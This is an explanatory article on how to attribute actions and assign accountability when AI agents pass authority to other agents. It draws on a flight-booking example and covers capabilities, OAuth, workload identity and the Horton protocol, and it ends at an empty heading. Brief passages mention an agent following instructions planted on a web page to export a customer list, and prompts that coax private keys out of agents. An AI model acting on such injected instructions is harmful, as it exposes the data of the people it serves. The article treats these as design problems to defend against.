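# Accountability and attribution when AI agents delegate authority onward

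## What has to be known when an agent passes authority on

An AI agent is software, usually running on a language model, that chooses and takes actions for someone else. To be useful, it needs authority, meaning the ability and permission to act on a resource, for example to read a mailbox, change a calendar or charge a bank account. Agents now often pass part of that authority to other agents, which may belong to other companies and may pass it on again. When the last agent does damage, somebody has to establish attribution, meaning whose conduct produced the outcome, and somebody has to take accountability, which means explaining the outcome and bearing its consequences. The outcome can be attributed to software, but only a person or an organisation can be accountable for it.

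Computer security long treated authority and accountability as belonging to the same entity. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability". This definition works well enough for a person at a terminal, but poorly when the person gives access to an agent, the agent makes the choices, and a second agent carries them out. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) describes the difficulty as a difference between authorizing an agent to spend money and authorizing it to make judgments.

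### A flight for 1,900 euros

Dana asks her assistant, an agent that Alice's company runs, to book a flight for under 300 euros. The assistant cannot sell tickets, so it passes the job to a booking agent that Bob's company runs, along with access to Dana's payment account at Carol's bank. The booking agent buys a non-refundable ticket for 1,900 euros. The bank pays, and Dana wants her money back.

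The case adapts one from *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026). Kühlewind and Birkholz submitted this draft to the body that sets internet standards, and it has no official standing so far. In their version, a user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and no way to tell which of the three agents was at fault. They point out that little help comes from ordinary logs, which typically record only the execution ("payment executed") without linking it to what the user wanted, who approved it or who passed the job to whom.

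Suppose Carol's log has one line of that kind. Dana's complaint turns on four questions, and the line runs them together:

- Who performed the act? Bob's booking agent sent the charge.
- On whose authority? Dana's, though she meant to give only 300 euros' worth of it, and the access that the assistant passed on had no such limit.
- Through which parties? From Dana to the assistant, and from the assistant to the booking agent.
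- Who must answer for it?

The first three answers do not determine the fourth. The assistant may have dropped the price limit when it rewrote Dana's request, in which case the booking agent followed the message it received and the error began at Alice's company. The limit may instead have arrived intact and been ignored by the booking agent. A fare supplier, who never held any of Dana's authority, may have listed the ticket at 190 euros by mistake. Or Dana might have told the assistant an hour earlier that she had to be in Lisbon by Friday whatever it cost. In all four cases, the same agent sends the same charge on the same person's authority through the same parties, and the entry in Carol's log is identical.

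### Permission and cause

Carol can check that the booking agent had permission to charge the account, but that doesn't tell her who caused the charge. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates the question of who may act, which much recent work addresses, from the question of who actually caused an outcome across a chain of agents, which it calls largely open. In its example, agent A gives a task to agent B, which invokes a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service, which returns sensitive data. The log records B's call, but not that A started the task or that the software picked the add-on while it was running, so an investigator may well trace the outcome no further than B.

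The gap is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The staff had given the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, but the directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the output overwrite the billing file.

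Every check in that story worked. Hardy asks who is to blame and clears the code that wrote the output, which was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission for an unrelated purpose. A perfect record of the write that did the damage would show a user, a compiler and a valid permission, but not the decision to grant that permission, which made the accident possible. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both the user and the system's owners, and had no way to indicate which authority it was using for a given file. Bob's booking agent is in much the same position, because it holds Dana's authority to pay and Bob's company's authority to deal with airlines.

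### Lists, capabilities, tokens and signatures

Two families of mechanism decide what a program may do, and a small table of permissions is enough to explain both.

| | Dana's payment account | Dana's calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | view, pay | read, write |
| Assistant | pay | read |
| Booking agent | pay | nothing |

An access control list is a column of this table, kept with the resource. Carol's bank keeps a list for Dana's account. When a request arrives, the bank establishes who is making it and looks for that identity on the list. A capability is closer to a single entry in a row, held by the party that uses it. Saltzer and Schroeder called it an "unforgeable ticket". The ticket both identifies the resource and permits its use, so the bank has to check the ticket but can ignore who brought it.

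Access control lists and capabilities differ in how authority is passed on. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that they seem equivalent because people compare them as a static table of permissions. To add the booking agent to an access control list, someone with permission to edit the list has to make the change, and they need a name for the agent. With capabilities, the assistant can pass the authority along with the job, provided it can already reach the booking agent.

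Authority usually passes between companies in tokens. A token is a data object that a program presents to show what it may do. Each named statement inside it, such as whose account it concerns, is called a claim. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the standard for swapping one token for another. It is part of OAuth, the framework behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who presents them.

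Digital signatures prevent people from forging tokens. The issuer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing combines the private key with the exact contents of the token, and anyone with the public key can check the result. If someone changes "300" to "3,000" afterwards, the check fails. Nian and colleagues point out that an outsider can also verify signed log entries without relying on the system that produced them.

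A signature proves who signed a text and that nobody has altered it since. It does not prove that the text is true or explain a decision. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol turns the user's instruction into a signed "Intent Mandate" and the particular purchase into a signed "Cart Mandate". If the user has authorised a task in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase precisely meets the conditions in the Intent Mandate. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) reports that such records can show what information each participant had, but its headline calls the protocol "no help when it buys something you didn't approve". That seems too harsh in Dana's case. A signed copy of the instruction that reached Bob's agent would show whether the 300-euro limit was still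 in it, and so whether to look first at Alice's company or at Bob's. It would not show why an agent that had the limit exceeded it.

### Delegation and impersonation

Even the plainest of the four questions, who performed the act, has an answer in Carol's log only if the booking agent arrives under its own name. Jones and colleagues define the two possibilities. Under impersonation, party A receives rights of party B and is indistinguishable from B to whoever receives the token. Under delegation, A keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that A is acting for B. The same charge then leaves one of two lines at the bank:

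```
Impersonation
10:42  charge 1,900.00 EUR  account: Dana  actor: Dana

Delegation
10:42  charge 1,900.00 EUR  account: Dana  actor: Bob's booking agent
       on behalf of: Dana
```

With the first line, Dana has to dispute a record in her own name, because as far as the bank can tell, she bought the ticket. Carol can prevent a second charge only by blocking Dana. With the second line, Carol can block the booking agent and leave Dana's account open.

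The second line still omits Alice's assistant and the limit of 300 euros. OAuth tokens have a field for the acting party, the act claim, which can also list earlier ones. The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz includes the whole delegation chain, the ordered list of parties from the user to the one who acted, in each record of an action.

Impersonation was common when South surveyed the field in October 2025. Services often logged an agent's call exactly as they would have logged the user's own, which South's white paper calls "a black hole for accountability and forensics". Agents that operate a web browser are the hardest case, because they click through the same pages as a person and the website can barely tell the two apart. The standard by Jones and colleagues lets the authorization server, the service that issues the tokens, decide whether a token names both the user and the agent.

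Impersonation does not necessarily give an agent more power than delegation does. The standard lets an issuer limit an impersonating token in scope or time, even to a single use. Carol's bank could issue one that pays at most 300 euros, once, within the hour, and the log would still show Dana as the buyer. The booking agent could also appear under its own name and have full control of the account. Limiting the damage a party can do is separate from making it easy to trace, and for decades the main designs achieved one at the expense of the other.

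### Someone to blame, or less to be blamed for

*Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) distinguishes proactive control, which limits the harm a program can do, from reactive control, which finds the party behind repeated abuse and suspends its access. The paper treats the two as complementary and gives a wiki as an example. Visitors may edit pages but may only read the page history, so editors can always repair vandalism. The site can therefore let strangers in and ban the vandals later.

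Access control lists work well for reactive control. The system tags each action with the user it supposedly serves, so there is always someone to blame and an account to suspend. They are weak at proactive control because a program runs with all of its user's privileges. The paper's example is Solitaire, which needs almost nothing from the computer but can do anything to the user's files that the user can.

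A list could in principle have a separate entry for each running program, but *Capability Myths* explains why that seldom happens. Somebody has to keep the list current, which is hard when programs start and stop all the time, so administrators list things that stay put, such as user accounts. Miller and colleagues knew of no list-based system that treated individual running programs as separate parties. Vendors have since begun to give agents their own identities, but keeping a list current has also become harder, since an agent may start a sub-agent (an agent that another agent calls) for one small task and end it moments later. If Carol's list has only Dana on it, every program working for Dana is treated as Dana.

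Capabilities make the opposite trade-off. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler one capability for the statistics file and have the user supply another for the debugging output. A user with no capability for the billing file then cannot direct the compiler to write to it. For the flight, the assistant would pass on a capability for one payment of at most 300 euros. The bank would then refuse the 1,900-euro charge, whichever agent lost or ignored the limit, so there would be no overcharge to investigate.

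But capabilities work for whoever holds them. Suppose the booking agent hands the 300-euro capability to a reseller's agent, which spends 290 euros on a worthless voucher. Carol can see that someone used a valid capability, but not whether it was Bob's agent or the reseller's. The assistant can still cut off access without knowing who has it, as Miller and colleagues describe, by passing on an intermediary that forwards requests to the account and later switching the forwarding off. But this cuts off everyone who got access through that intermediary, including those who used it carefully.

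Capabilities have long been criticized for not recording who is responsible for their use. In 2007, Miller, Donnelley and Karp considered this the only old criticism of capabilities that nobody had refuted, and it had led some designers to avoid them. They responded with Horton, a protocol that attaches a responsible identity to each capability as it is passed on.

For Dana, the limit matters more than the log, because even the best log can't recover the money spent on a non-refundable ticket. But a limit only covers what someone thought to write down. A 290-euro flight that lands a day after her meeting is within budget and passes every check at the bank, and the only remedy left is to find out which agent chose it and on what instructions.

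## Deciding who counts as a separate party

An agent may appear in Carol's log under its own name even though another agent did the work. Suppose Bob's booking agent started a sub-agent, a fare buyer, to buy Dana's ticket. The fare buyer compared prices, charged Dana's account and shut down forty seconds later. Long before Dana wanted a flight, Bob's company had chosen whose identity its sub-agents would use, and whether the fare buyer appears in Carol's log depends on that choice.

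### Four ways to name the fare buyer

| Identity the fare buyer uses | Carol's log | What Carol still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's | Dana paid 1,900 euros | Whether any software was involved |
| The booking agent's | Booking agent paid, for Dana | Whether the booking agent paid or started something else that did |
| Its own, for this run only | Run 92ae paid, for Dana | What run 92ae was, and whether it has caused trouble before |
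| Its own, registered with a human owner | Fare buyer paid, for Dana | Which of the fare buyer's many runs paid |

Using Dana's identity is impersonation, which can hide an attack as well as a mistake. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) describes an agent that follows instructions on a web page to export a customer list, while the security log shows only the employee whose token the agent holds.

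Using the booking agent's identity is simple, and it may be enough for Dana, since Bob's company runs both programs. It is less useful to anyone who has to repair the fault. Carol cannot block only the fare buyer. She can only block the booking agent, which stops bookings for all of Bob's customers.

An identity for each run is the most exact, but it stops being useful almost immediately without good records. "Run 92ae" means nothing in January unless Bob's company has recorded which program it was and what started it. Carol also can't spot a pattern, because bad charges from a hundred runs of the same faulty program would appear under a hundred different identities. With a registered identity, she can see the pattern and block the program. She can also ask for its owner, although the owner's name will normally be in Bob's directory and not in her log. The best entry combines the last two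 rows, as in "fare buyer, run 92ae".

### One program, thousands of runs

OAuth developed around software that companies register once and run for years. In OAuth, a registered application is a client with one identifier, the client_id. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile*, a proposal without official standing, points out that an agent platform registers one client_id and then runs many agents under it at the same time, one for each session or task. The services these agents call can identify only the platform, not the individual agent.

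McGuinness, in *Client Instances Are Actors Not New Clients*, imagines investigating a data leak when the running copies of an agent have no individual names. A vendor's planning agent, acting for an employee of a client company, copies 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The token was valid, the employee had approved the access and the cryptographic key matched. The company therefore knows the application and the employee, but it can't tell which of the vendor's thousands of running copies made the call, or whether another copy had started that one. The vendor may have to switch the agent off for every customer. If each copy had a name, the vendor could withdraw one copy's credentials, though tokens already issued to it might keep working until they expired.

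If every copy were registered as a separate client, 1,000 agents that each start five sub-agents a day would produce about 1.8 million registrations a year, by McGuinness's estimate. Anyone setting a rule for the whole application would also have to work out which of those identifiers belong to it. The proposal keeps the single registration and adds an identifier for each running instance. This identifier must stay the same for as long as the instance runs, and the issuer may not give it to another instance while an audit might still need it.

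That identifier also may not come from the instance's cryptographic key. Keys change, and readers of a log can't tell which program a key's fingerprint belongs to without a table that matches fingerprints to programs. Nobody has such a table for programs that create a new key each time they start.

According to McGuinness, the platform's own control software will typically assign the names. This leaves a weakness, because if Dana suspects Bob's company, she has to rely on that company's systems to identify which run was which. A delegate can also have a different name from its delegator without being independent of it.

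The difference between a piece of software and one instance of it came up in November 2026, when the OAuth and Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) groups held a joint session at the 127th meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in San Francisco. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that the session discussed the assumptions behind OAuth's client identifiers, and adds that people have often been vague about which of the two they mean. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent and asks what the service at the other end needs to know, but reports no agreed answer. Flanagan thinks that not everyone in a transaction needs every answer, and that a service can check an agent's authority without learning who granted it.

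That is right about the moment of payment, because Carol's bank needs a valid permission to charge the account and the run number makes no difference to whether it should pay. The run number matters later, when Dana complains. By then the fare buyer has been gone for weeks, so somebody has to record the number in advance, even though this reduces Dana's privacy somewhat.

### Workload identity

WIMSE works with "workloads", which are pieces of running software such as a container or a server process. A workload's identity consists of an identifier and a credential. The identifier is a name within a trust domain, which is a set of systems under one authority that issues identities and sets the rules. The fare buyer's identifier might be `bob.example/fare-buyer/92ae`. The credential is a signed statement that ties this name to a public key, and the workload holds the matching private key. Minutes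 of the IETF group's July 2026 meeting mention two credential formats, a certificate and a signed token.

For the fare buyer, this would work as follows:

1. Bob's platform starts the fare buyer, which creates a pair of keys.
2. The issuer for Bob's domain checks which program is running and signs a credential with its name and public key.
3. The fare buyer attaches the credential to each request and signs the request with its private key.
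4. The recipient checks the issuer's signature on the credential, and then checks the request against the public key inside it.

If a credential is tied to a private key, a program that copies the credential from a log cannot use it without the key. A signature made with that key is therefore better evidence of who sent a request than a bearer token. A shared password is weaker evidence still, because any agent that knows it could have sent the request. IDPro's *Assembly Required* describes static, pre-shared credentials as an anti-pattern.

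Workload identity alone leaves open whether an identifier should name the software or the instance. Bob's company could give every copy of the fare buyer the same identifier, and each credential would still be valid.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, propose using WIMSE and OAuth for agents instead of inventing new protocols. Minutes of an IETF discussion in June 2026 give the reasoning that AI is software, that agents are workloads, and that an agent must be identified before anyone can sensibly decide what it may do. The draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz also maps an agent to a client in OAuth and a workload in WIMSE. In the July minutes, Brian Campbell, one of Kasselman's co-authors, says WIMSE is for use inside a trust domain and OAuth is for use outside it. Dana's booking crosses trust domains. Inside Bob's company, the fare buyer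 can show its workload credential, but at Carol's bank it arrives with an OAuth token, and the bank receives its name only if someone has put it in the token.

### Quoting Dana and acting for her

A name tells Carol which program sent a request, but she also has to know how that program stands to Dana. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, worked out a logic for this. Their "principals" include people, machines and communication channels, and also compound principals built from simpler ones. Three relations matter here:

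- **A ⇒ B**, "A speaks for B": if A says something, we may conclude that B says it too.
- **A|B**, "A quoting B": A says that B says something. B may have said nothing of the kind, since A "could be mistaken or lying".
- **A for B**: A acts on B's behalf, with authority that B has delegated.

Let D be Dana, A her assistant, and s the request "pay 290 euros". If Dana declares that A ⇒ D, every request from the assistant counts as hers, and Carol concludes that D says s. This formalizes impersonation, because Carol's conclusion doesn't mention the assistant.

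Suppose instead that the bank's access control list lets "A for D" make payments. The assistant sends a request that quotes Dana:

```
A says (D says s)        which means the same as        A|D says s
```

The assistant needs nobody's permission to send this. It could quote the Pope. A quotation commits only the party that makes it, and Carol has learned nothing yet about what Dana wants. To get from "A quoting D" to "A for D", she needs two more statements:

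```
(1)  D    says  (A|D ⇒ A for D)        Dana delegates
(2)  A|D  says  (A|D ⇒ A for D)        the assistant accepts
```

One axiom of the logic holds that D and A|D, when they make the same statement, jointly speak for "A for D". Another rule lets anyone who speaks for a principal appoint others to speak for it. Since D and A|D have both made the statement in brackets, Carol can accept it as true:

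```
(3)  A|D ⇒ A for D
(4)  A for D says s                    from (3) and the assistant's request
```

Line 4 matches the bank's list, so the bank pays.

Without line 1, Carol has only the assistant's word that it acts for Dana. If that were enough, any program could spend Dana's money by mentioning her name. Line 2 protects the assistant. Without it, Dana could let some other program make requests as "A for D", and the assistant would share the blame for payments it had never agreed to handle. Lampson and colleagues explain that both parties must consent because both contribute to what "A for D" says.

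The quotation also lets Carol tell the assistant's own requests from those it makes for Dana, because the assistant leaves the quotation out when it acts on its own account. Hardy's compiler had no such signal.

In a footnote, Lampson and colleagues define "for" in terms of quoting. They imagine a delegation server that quotes Dana whenever the assistant does, but only after she has told it about the delegation. The assistant then acts for Dana when it quotes her and the server confirms it as a second source. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) develops the logic more fully, with a formal language for access control lists. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes a working system that used the logic and treated roles and delegations as identities.

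Applying the same steps to Bob's booking agent, B, produces the principal "B for (A for D)", which names the whole delegation chain. Dana doesn't take part in this second round, because once line 3 holds, the assistant can make the new delegation by quoting her. Her one consent therefore lets the assistant bring in parties she has never heard of. The compound name also doesn't include her 300-euro limit. To apply that limit, Carol would need a narrower relation, mentioned by Lampson and colleagues, that lets one party speak for another only on certain requests. Their own safeguard is to have each delegation expire after perhaps 30 minutes, when the delegate must ask for a new one.

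### Agents with a named owner

A principal in this logic can be a machine, but Dana will eventually want to talk to a person. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a directory where companies register their agents, links each entry to the people responsible for the agent. Microsoft says the aim is to separate technical administration from business accountability. According to *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*, owners manage an agent's configuration and operation, while sponsors are accountable for its purpose, lifecycle decisions and access reviews.

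If Bob's company registered the fare buyer this way, an engineer might be its owner and Erin, who runs the sales department, might be its sponsor. The engineer could find out how the fare buyer was set up on the day it bought Dana's ticket. Erin would have to explain why it was allowed to buy non-refundable tickets. Being the sponsor makes her answerable inside the company, but does not by itself make her liable to Dana.

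In Microsoft's system, companies create agent identities from a template called a blueprint, which holds the credentials. Ten agents from one blueprint have ten names in the register, but anyone who steals the blueprint's credentials could obtain tokens for all of them. Agents can also have user accounts for services that expect a user, and *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) notes that the sponsors of such an account differ from those of the agent identity. An investigator may therefore have to check two entries in the register to find the right person.

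The activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to access a company's Microsoft data, record an agent identity as an application and an agent's user account as a user. Microsoft tells administrators to match these entries against the separate sign-in logs to find out which ones came from agents.

Agents also keep running after the people who registered them change jobs. Since the fare buyer's credentials belong to its blueprint, closing Erin's account when she leaves does not stop the agent from buying tickets. Someone has to appoint a new sponsor. Microsoft lets anyone with an administrator role for agents do this, as well as the blueprint's existing owners, so if the only owner has left too, an administrator has to do it. Microsoft also lists Lifecycle Workflows, which automates what happens when staff join, move or leave, among the tools for managing agents.

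Suppose Erin leaves in November, and Dana complains in January about a ticket from October. The directory now shows Erin's successor, who can suspend the fare buyer or cut back its access but had no part in deciding what it could buy in October. To find out who decided that, Bob's company needs a dated history of the fare buyer's owners and sponsors as well as the current list.

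## Passing on access between parties who distrust each other: the Horton protocol

A register of owners helps Carol only if her log names the fare buyer, and a plain capability doesn't put a name there. For this complaint, Miller and colleagues cite a 1987 technical report in which Gligor and four co-authors examined whether traditional capability systems could meet the US government's criteria for secure computers.

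The Horton protocol records who is responsible for access as part of passing it on. When Alice passes access to Bob, Carol issues separate access for Bob and notes that he is responsible for it. Its designers, Miller and colleagues, call this delegating responsibility, meaning passing on authority and assigning the blame for its use in the same step. In 2007 they knew of systems that could do either, but none that could do both.

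### Proxies, stubs and sealed boxes

Horton belongs to a style of programming in which software consists of objects that send each other messages, and an object can use another only if it holds a reference to it. The reference is the capability. In the paper's example, an object A sends a message to an object B and includes a reference to an object C. For the flight, A is Dana's assistant, B is the booking agent and C is her payment account:

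```
bookingAgent.book(account)
```

If the assistant had direct references to both, the booking agent would now get a direct reference to the account, and Carol could not tell its payments from the assistant's. So Alice, Bob and Carol (who stand for their companies here) each put small objects of their own in between. A proxy sits at the sender's end of a connection and forwards messages. A stub sits at the receiver's end and delivers them to the real object. Each proxy and stub carries a tag with the name of the party at the other end. Two connections exist before the booking, and Horton adds one more:

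```
Before
  assistant     → P1 [tag: Bob]   → S1 [tag: Alice] → booking agent
  assistant     → P2 [tag: Carol] → S2 [tag: Alice] → account

After
  booking agent → P3 [tag: Carol] → S3 [tag: Bob]   → account
```

P1 and P2 belong to Alice, S1 and P3 to Bob, and S2 and S3 to Carol.

The protocol assumes that Alice is already connected to Bob and to the bank, and doesn't explain how those connections were made. Miller and colleagues treat the problem like a proof by induction and cover only the inductive step, showing that if blame falls on the right party in the existing connections, it does in the new one too.

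The assistant and the booking agent don't need to know about any of this. This helps when they run on language models, because the tags are kept in ordinary code that the model can't rewrite. An assistant that has read a malicious web page may still send a foolish request, but the request carries Alice's name. The code does need some protection from the agent, because P1 has to read the stub and the name stored inside P2. If the assistant could read them too, it could extract S2 and give it away. *Responsibility Tracking (Horton)* documents an implementation in the programming language Scala that keeps these details in a private table for each party.

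Each party's identity has two parts, a public object called Who and a private one called Be. Anyone who has Bob's Who can use it to seal something in a box that only the holder of Bob's Be can open. Public-key encryption works the same way, with Who as the public key and Be as the private key. A seal controls who can open the box but, unlike a signature, doesn't reveal who sealed it.

Bob has to guard his Be object, because anyone who holds it can pass for him. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation), Bucci, Caballero and colleagues doubt that language-model agents can be trusted with such secrets, since a clever enough prompt may get them to reveal a private key. Karp, who edited the draft and helped design Horton, proposes in it an "Agent Policy Enforcer", a conventional program that holds the secrets and uses them on the agent's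 behalf. Horton's proxies and stubs would be a natural place for such a program.

### The hand-over, step by step

1. The assistant calls `book(account)`. What it actually holds are the two proxies, so P1 receives the message, with P2 as its argument.
2. P1 looks inside P2 and finds the stub S2 and Carol's Who.
3. P1 sends S2 the message `intro`, along with Bob's Who. Alice is asking Carol to set up access for Bob.
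4. S2 creates a new stub, S3, which leads to the same account but carries Bob's name. Carol can log that Alice introduced Bob.
5. S2 wraps S3 so that only Bob can unwrap it, and returns the package to P1.
6. P1 logs the request to Bob and sends it to his stub S1, with the package and Carol's Who.
7. S1 unwraps the package, which takes a short exchange with Carol, and builds the proxy P3 around the stub inside. P3 carries Carol's name. Bob can log that Alice made the request.
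8. S1 calls `book` on the booking agent and gives it P3 as the account.

When the booking agent pays for the ticket, the charge goes through P3 and S3. The logs then read roughly as follows:

```
Alice   I ask Bob to book
Carol   Alice asks me to meet Bob
Bob     Alice asks me to book
Bob     I ask Carol to pay 1,900 EUR
Carol   Bob asks me to pay 1,900 EUR
```

The Scala demonstration prints a log like this for a toy message. It also prints an extra line in which Bob asks Carol to meet Carol, because the code requires every message to carry an object and the demonstration sends Carol's own object back to her.

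If Bob's agent passes the account to the reseller with the worthless voucher, Carol's log will show that Bob introduced the reseller and that the reseller made the charge. In their May 2007 draft, Miller and colleagues claim that Horton, unlike access control lists, makes the full chain of responsibility available in this way. The published version omits that sentence, but Carol can still reconstruct the chain by reading her introductions in order.

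### Who can cut off whom

Alice can stop using Bob's services by shutting off P1, and Bob can refuse Alice's requests by shutting off S1. If Carol's bank becomes unreliable, Bob can shut off P3. Carol can shut off S3, which ends Bob's access to Dana's account without affecting Alice's access.

The reverse case, in which Carol shuts off Alice's stub, is harder because Bob's stub keeps working, since S3 leads straight to the account without passing through S2. This is fine if Bob is an honest supplier in the middle of a booking, but dangerous if "Bob" is a second identity that Alice introduced because she saw trouble coming. In *Delegation technologies*, a mailing-list discussion among capability researchers, Karp (2026) warns that anyone who revokes access must also revoke everything further down the chain or be vulnerable to such "sock puppets". Rob Meijer described another approach, in which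 the delegations made by a party who loses access stay in place until the person who revoked that access decides about each one. Karp replied that this person rarely knows who received them. Under Horton, Carol knows because she made every stub herself.

Alice has less control. In the published code, a stub accepts only the messages `intro` and `deliver`, so if she regrets bringing in Bob, she has to ask Carol to shut off S3. Miller and colleagues describe the code as the minimum needed to take part in the protocol, and Carol could easily add a message for such requests.

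Horton also doesn't enforce the price limit. S3 gives Bob access to the whole account, just as Alice had. Programmers usually narrow a capability by wrapping it in an object that lets only some requests through, and Chris Hibbert, writing in Karp's discussion, recalls several systems in which this was trivial. But if Alice does the wrapping, each payment runs through her wrapper and then through S2, so Carol again logs it under Alice's name. To limit Bob's spending and have his payments logged under his own name, Alice needs the bank to make a limited account object, perhaps with a call like `account.upTo(300)`, and she has to pass that object to Bob. The bank would then refuse the 1,900-euro charge and record that Bob had tried to make it.

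### How Alice could frame the others

The wrapping in steps 5 and 7 is the most complicated part of Horton. Miller and colleagues justify it by showing what goes wrong without it, and their download page has working code for each failure.

Alice could skip the procedure by giving Bob her own stub, S2, but Carol would then blame Alice for whatever Bob did with it.

Suppose instead that Carol makes S3 and returns it to Alice unwrapped, for Alice to forward. Alice's proxy then has a working stub with Bob's name on it, so Alice can charge Dana's account through S3 and Carol will blame Bob. The download page calls this "Alice frames Bob".

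To fix this, Carol could seal S3 in a box that only Bob can open. That stops Alice from using S3, but it doesn't prevent an attack called "Alice frames Carol". Alice also has Bob's Who, so she can build a fake payment account, seal it in a box for Bob and tell him that it comes from Carol. Bob opens the box, finds something that behaves like an account and tags it with Carol's name. The fake account could confirm every payment without moving any money. Bob's company would pay the airline, wait for its 1,900 euros and complain to the bank.

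Horton closes both gaps by having Carol put a function in the box instead of the stub. Miller and colleagues wrote their code in E, a language built around capabilities. In Python, the two halves of the exchange would look like this:

```python
def wrap(stub, bobs_who, carols_be):         # runs on Carol's side
    def provide(reply_box):
        put = carols_be.unseal(reply_box)
        put(stub)
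    return bobs_who.seal(provide)

def unwrap(package, carols_who, bobs_be):    # runs on Bob's side
    slot = []
    provide = bobs_be.unseal(package)
    provide(carols_who.seal(slot.append))
    return slot[0] if slot else None
```

Bob opens the package and finds the function `provide`. He creates an empty slot and a function that fills it, then seals that function in a box only Carol can open. He calls `provide` with this box. Carol's code opens the box and uses the function inside to put S3 into the slot.

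Alice carries the package to Bob but can't open it, so she never gets S3 and can't frame Bob. She can still send him her own package with a fake `provide` inside, and he will call it. But the fake function receives a box that only Carol can open, so Alice can't put her fake account into the slot. Bob ends up with nothing, but he doesn't blame the bank.

Alice can still deceive the other two into blaming her. She could get a second stub from Carol in her own name and give it to Bob as if the service were hers. Carol would then blame Alice for the requests and Bob would blame Alice for the service, even though Bob and Carol exchange messages directly. Miller and colleagues consider this "a feature, not a bug", because it lets Alice delegate authority and keep full responsibility for it. A travel company that promises Dana to answer for all of its suppliers might want this. The download page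 lists two techniques for doing this, both marked as not ready. One has unspecified "problems", and the other can leave Alice in the middle of every exchange.

### Is Bob really somebody else?

Alice could easily create a new pair of Who and Be objects, call it Bob, introduce it to the bank, empty Dana's account through it and then deny any involvement. Carol's log would list the withdrawals under Bob's name, which would be correct in the sense that they were made through that identity, even though Alice controlled it.

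Horton can't detect this, so Miller and colleagues make the blame depend on what Carol knows from elsewhere. Carol should hold Alice responsible for what Bob does until she has evidence that Bob is not Alice under another name. She can then blame Bob instead. The draft concludes that the attacks above in which Alice frames Bob do no harm if Carol lacks this evidence, because Carol would have blamed Alice anyway.

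Carol may well have evidence that Bob's company is independent, perhaps a merchant account it has held at her bank for ten years. If Bob's agent gives its new sub-agent, the fare buyer, a separate identity and introduces it to the bank, Carol gets a stub tagged "fare buyer", which she can shut off without stopping Bob's other bookings. But she has no reason to think the fare buyer is independent of Bob, and it isn't, so Bob remains responsible. If he is dishonest, shutting off the stub gains her little, because he can start another fare buyer under a new name a second later.

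A workload identifier such as `bob.example/fare-buyer/92ae` would help by tying the sub-agent to Bob's company. The lack of one would not prove that the sub-agent is independent, because Bob could run agents under another domain. Good evidence of independence has to come from outside the software, such as from a contract, a company register or a long history of separate dealings, and a sub-agent that runs for forty seconds will have none of these.

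Bucci and colleagues similarly point out that if someone drives into the back of your car, you care little about the serial number of theirs. They argue that an agent that exists for minutes or seconds can never be the responsible party. Only whoever gave it the task, or perhaps the provider of its model or tools, can be responsible. They add that tracking responsibility is nearly useless if it ends at a short-lived agent, because nobody can punish one. Under Horton, it therefore makes sense to give the fare buyer a separate identity as a switch, but to blame Bob's company.

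Some recent software for governing agents always holds the top agent responsible for what its sub-agents do. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source system that gives each agent a trust score. When an orchestrator (an agent that hands out work to others) starts a sub-agent that misbehaves, the system deducts points from the orchestrator. Scores start at 50, and the orchestrator loses 3 points each time a sub-agent uses a tool outside its permitted set. The twelfth such violation takes the score below 15, which the system classes as blocked.

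This is sensible inside Bob's company, where the booking agent and the fare buyer have the same owner, but it can be unfair between companies. If the assistant passed on Dana's limit and Bob's agent ignored it, such a rule would still blame Alice's assistant, even if the bank had known Bob's company for ten years. Horton lets Carol shift the blame when she has grounds to. Quadri mentions Horton as a way to attribute actions during an audit, which understates its use. S3 also carries Bob's name when the request comes in, and the published code marks a place where a stub can check a request before delivering it.

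### Logs that convince only their owners

Suppose Carol shows Dana the line in which Bob asks for 1,900 euros. Bob's company can reply that Carol typed the line herself, and Horton provides no way to settle the dispute, because its messages are unsigned and a sealed box doesn't show who sealed it.

Miller and colleagues intended this because they wanted to avoid non-repudiation, which keeps a party from later denying what it sent. In return, they accept that Bob can write false entries in his own log and mislead himself. They cite work by Aumann and Rabin on deniable authentication, which lets the recipient of a message be sure who sent it without being able to prove it to anyone else.

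Such a log is enough for Carol's own decisions, since she needs to know whose stub to shut off and has no motive to falsify her own log. It is also enough for Alice to decide whether to use Bob again. Dana's refund is harder to decide because it depends on whether the request that reached Bob included the 300-euro limit. Alice's proxy logged the request as it left, and Bob's stub logged it as it arrived. If the two logs agree, that settles the question for anyone who doubts that the two companies would collude. If Alice's log includes the limit and Bob's doesn't, one log is false, and an outsider would need signed evidence to tell which.

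### Carol takes part in every hand-over

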